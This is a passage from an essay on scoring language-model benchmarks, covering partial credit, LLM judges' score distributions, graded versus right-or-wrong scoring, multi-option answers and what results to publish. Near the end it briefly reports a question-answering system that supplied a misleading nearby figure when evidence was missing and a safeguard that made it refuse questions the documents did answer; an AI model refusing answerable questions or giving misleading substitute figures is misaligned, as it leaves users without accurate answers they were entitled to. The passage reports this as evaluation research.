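On about 47 questions, nearly a quarter, the model was at least partly right in one format and wrong in the other. In one case it described pillows as lying "side by side in rows" but missed that they formed a triangle. Multiple choice scores this answer zero, the same as an answer that gets nothing about the layout right.

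The close match also depends on giving partial answers half a mark. At a quarter of a mark each, the total would be 50.0%, and at three quarters it would be 60.0%. With one model and 200 questions, the pilot can't show whether half credit would change a ranking. It does show that two formats with the same total aren't interchangeable when the evaluator wants to know which questions a model can answer.

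Graders can remain reliable when a scale has more levels. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) graded free-text solutions to detective cases from 0 to 3, according to how many elements of the model answer were present and correct. GPT-4.1 gave the same grade as a person 87.4% of the time, while two people gave the same grade 88.6% of the time. By contrast, agreement fell sharply when Sharma and colleagues added a "partially satisfied" verdict to their research tasks. One likely reason is that Leelawat and Griffin gave their graders two or three examples of every grade for every question. They also wrote the test answers themselves, and these may have been easier to grade than real ones.

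### The case for keeping the distribution

Girrbach and colleagues reduced ties by averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking a single score. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared this average with the judge's most likely score in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). They used GPT-4o and three small open models to judge pairs of chatbot responses for which people had a clear preference. The average identified the preferred response more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons.

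When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, the results on a benchmark called RewardBench were:

| Judge | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, average score | Pairs tied on the most likely score | Average right on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties, which had earned half a point each. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were tied, and getting 72% instead of 50% on them accounts for 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Using a finer scale did not prevent ties, since the most likely scores on a scale from 1 to 99 still tied on 20% of GPT-4o's pairs and 24% of Llama's.

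Asking the judges to reason before scoring removed much of this information. It cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half and lowered the accuracy of Llama's average from 79.3% to 72.7%. An evaluator whose judge always reasons first should check how much spread is left before relying on the average.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with six small open judges rating summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translations. Average scores usually followed human ratings more closely than the most likely scores did. Each of the five score ranges tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

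They also trained a small program to combine the six judges and varied its inputs. Its mean rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with only the most likely scores, 0.310 with only the averages and 0.367 with both. Adding measures such as the spread raised it to 0.378, but that gain could be due to chance. An evaluator without access to the full probabilities can therefore get much of the benefit from the two simple scores.

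The best summary also depends on how the evaluator counts errors. Suppose a judge gives a 60% chance to a score of 5 and a 40% chance to a score of 1, and these probabilities are right. The average, 3.4, has an expected squared error of 3.84, compared with 6.4 for the most likely score. But the average never matches the true score exactly, as the most likely score does 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove in general that if the probabilities are calibrated, the average minimises squared error and the most likely score minimises the chance of a wrong label.

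Neither study tested weights on a list of answer options, but the argument about ties should still apply, because a hard label also discards small differences between options.

### The case for two levels

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to prefer right-or-wrong scoring when there are no human labels. If a judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, then under right-or-wrong scoring the share of answers it accepts rises steadily with the true share of correct answers. Even if every model's score is wrong, the scores put the models in the right order when there are enough questions.

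With three levels, this guarantee fails. Suppose a judge marks answers as wrong (0), half right (0.5) or right (1), and reports the following for two models:

| | Wrong | Half right | Right | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Model Y | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.45 |

If the judge makes no errors, Model Y is better. But if the judge marks right and wrong answers perfectly and rejects 60% of the half-right ones, all of Model X's answers could be half right, in which case Model X would be better, with a true mean of 0.50. Both explanations fit the reported figures exactly, so scoring more answers with the same judge can't show which is true. Settling this takes human labels, which show how the judge treats half-right answers.

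The guarantee for two-level scoring depends on equal error rates, and Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed that this assumption can fail badly. Vossler and colleagues extend the result to judges that treat their own answers differently, provided there are at least two judges and four models, but not to a judge that favours long answers when only some models write them. Two-level scoring also preserves only the ranking by share of fully correct answers, which may differ from the ranking by average quality if some answers really are half right.

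The experiments give weaker support for using two levels than the theory does. Vossler and colleagues estimated rankings on five benchmarks while allowing the judges' error rates to differ more and more between models. The rankings barely changed on GPQA, which has two levels, or on MT-Bench and SummEval, which have more. They changed most on MMLU-Pro, which has two levels, where the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77. On Omni-MATH, which has three levels, it fell to 0.86. The models' scores were close together on Omni-MATH and far apart on MT-Bench, so the distance between models seems to matter at least as much as the number of levels.

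A yes-or-no verdict is the safer basis for a ranking when there are no human labels. If the evaluator has a few hundred labels, they can check how the judge treats partial answers, which makes the extra information in a graded score worth using.

### When naming several options pays

A respondent who isn't sure can name more than one option, and some scoring rules reward this. Suppose a respondent has ruled out C and D, and thinks A has a 60% chance of being correct and B a 40% chance. The table gives the expected score for three answers.

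| Scoring rule | "A" | "A or B" | "A, B, C or D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if the answer mentions the key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight split equally over the named options | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The same weights, correct from 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Any list of options counts as wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 for the key, −1/3 for each wrong option named | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 minus half the squared error of the weights | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

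The first rule is easy to adopt by accident. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) has its judge accept an answer if any part contains the right information, so that long answers don't lose marks for their length. The judge agreed well with two of the researchers (kappas of 0.81 and 0.73), but they used the same criteria, so their agreement can't show whether the rule rewards answers that list several options. The commitment rubric has the same weakness on a benchmark, because it can give both A and B a weight of 1. It was written for questionnaires, where naming both may honestly describe what someone would do.

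Splitting the weight equally among the options an answer names removes the gain from naming several. The expected score is then the average probability of the named options, which can't be higher than the probability of the most probable one. A threshold of exactly 0.5 brings the gain back, because when an answer names two options, each gets 0.5 and passes. If the weights sum to 1, the threshold should be above 0.5.

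The rule with deductions comes from ordinary multiple-choice tests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gives models the rule in a prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(N − 1) points, where N is the number of options, and abstaining earns 0. With four options, blind guessing earns nothing on average. If the evaluator applies the deduction to every wrong option a respondent lists, naming an option raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The respondent in the example gains by naming both A and B, but naming all four earns nothing. The rule rewards a respondent for ruling options out, which may be what the evaluator wants.

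The squared-error rule is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. It is the only rule in the table that rewards respondents most for stating their actual probabilities. Here, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would earn 0.76. Someone who knows nothing and spreads the weight evenly over four options still gets 0.63, so scores should be compared with that baseline. The rule works best when respondents state the weights themselves, because a grader who reads "probably A, but it could be B" can only guess whether that means 0.6 or 0.9.

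If the benchmark should measure whether a model can commit to an answer, the simplest solution is to ask for one answer and mark a response wrong if it lists several options without choosing one. The grader then has to distinguish such lists from a single answer worded cautiously, such as "I think it's A". *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of how models rate job candidates, includes a judge prompt with an instruction not to penalise hedged wording unless it changes the meaning. The prompt gives "I always take initiative" and "I try to take initiative" as equivalent, though many readers would see a difference.

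Strict rules against hedging can cause unnecessary refusals. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, found that when one system couldn't answer from the documents, it mostly said that the evidence was missing and then supplied a nearby figure. For someone who needs the figure for a particular year, that can be as misleading as a confident error. An added safeguard turned some of these hedges into clean refusals, but it also made the system refuse questions that the documents did answer. Evaluators should therefore count lists, refusals and hedges separately, because a single score can hide a fall in one and a rise in another.

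### Questionnaires without a key

Questionnaire results can be computed by averaging the soft labels or by counting each respondent's top option, and these methods can also disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents have soft labels of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and the other 40 have 1.0 for A. Counting top options gives B a majority of 60 to 40, but averaging puts A ahead, 0.64 to 0.36.

Counting top options shows how many respondents lean mainly towards each option, while averaging the weights shows how much weight each option has overall, including from respondents who lean mainly towards another. If the weights are vote shares, an option's average is also its share of all the graders' votes.

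Suppose 100 respondents all write "I'd talk to her first and tell our manager if she didn't fix it", and each answer is labeled 0.3 A and 0.7 B. Counting only the top option gives B 100%, while averaging the weights gives it 70%. If the evaluator wants to know what people would do first, 100% is right, because nobody proposed going straight to the manager. If the weights are calibrated and express doubt about which option each respondent meant, 70% is the better estimate.

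An average can also hide whether a group is divided. Fifty respondents who choose A and fifty who choose B have the same average as a hundred whose labels are all A 0.5 and B 0.5. The first group disagrees, while everyone in the second may have written that the answer depends on how serious the error is. Counting each respondent's top option doesn't help, because the second group's labels are all ties. Breaking every tie in favour of A would make the group look unanimous for A, a view nobody expressed. It is better to report ties as a separate category.

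Under the commitment rubric, the clearest summary is often a breakdown of responses for each option rather than an average or a top-option count. The evaluator can report the share of respondents who would do it, the share who would do it only in some cases, and the share who would not. These figures keep scores of 0.5 separate from scores of 1 and need no rescaling.

If averages and top-option counts support different conclusions, the report should include both, because the result then depends on how mixed answers are scored.

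### What a benchmark should publish

Other people can apply a different scoring rule only if they have the individual labels, because a model's overall hard score can't be converted into a soft score, or its average weight into a hard score.

| Publish for every answer | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| The question, all the options and the key | Find faulty questions and apply corrected keys |
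| The full answer, and the exact text that the judge saw | Use another judge or matcher |
| The score for every option before normalising, and the reason for any N | Calculate any soft or hard score, at any cut |
| The method that produced the label | Separate the answers that a program scored from those that a judge scored |
| Any human labels, with one row per grader | Recalculate agreement and correct the totals |
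| A code for answers that share a source, such as one video | Calculate honest error margins |

The release also needs the rubric, the judge's exact version, and the full prompt. Liu and colleagues ask for at least the score range, the method of extracting the score, and whether an average came from the judge's probabilities or from its written scores. Providers can change or withdraw a commercial judge, so the stored scores may be the only way to reproduce a result.

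The release should include the judge's input because that input can change the score even when the answer is the same. In *MARO*, the same answers got different scores when only the accompanying record of the system's intermediate steps differed. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* removes a model's reasoning before the judge sees the answer, and asks the judge to justify each verdict in writing. Publishing these justifications would let readers see why two judges disagreed.

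Two of the video benchmarks show why it is useful to keep the raw answers. The scorer released with QBench-Video accepts only a bare letter, but in one test without video, 562 of 868 answers had the letter in brackets. The official scorer gave that run 17.3%, while a program that could read the brackets gave it 50.8%. For LVBench, 34 annotators answered the questions again and corrected about a fifth of the answer keys. On the 1,530 questions they could answer, the corrections raised direct answering from 84.1% to 84.9% and Gaia from 82.2% to 86.3%, which put Gaia ahead. Anyone who had kept the individual answers could repeat that calculation without rerunning either system.

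The benchmark's report should name the main score and the cutoff before anyone sees the results. It should then give the average weight next to the hard score at several cutoffs, such as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, along with each model's share of abstentions.
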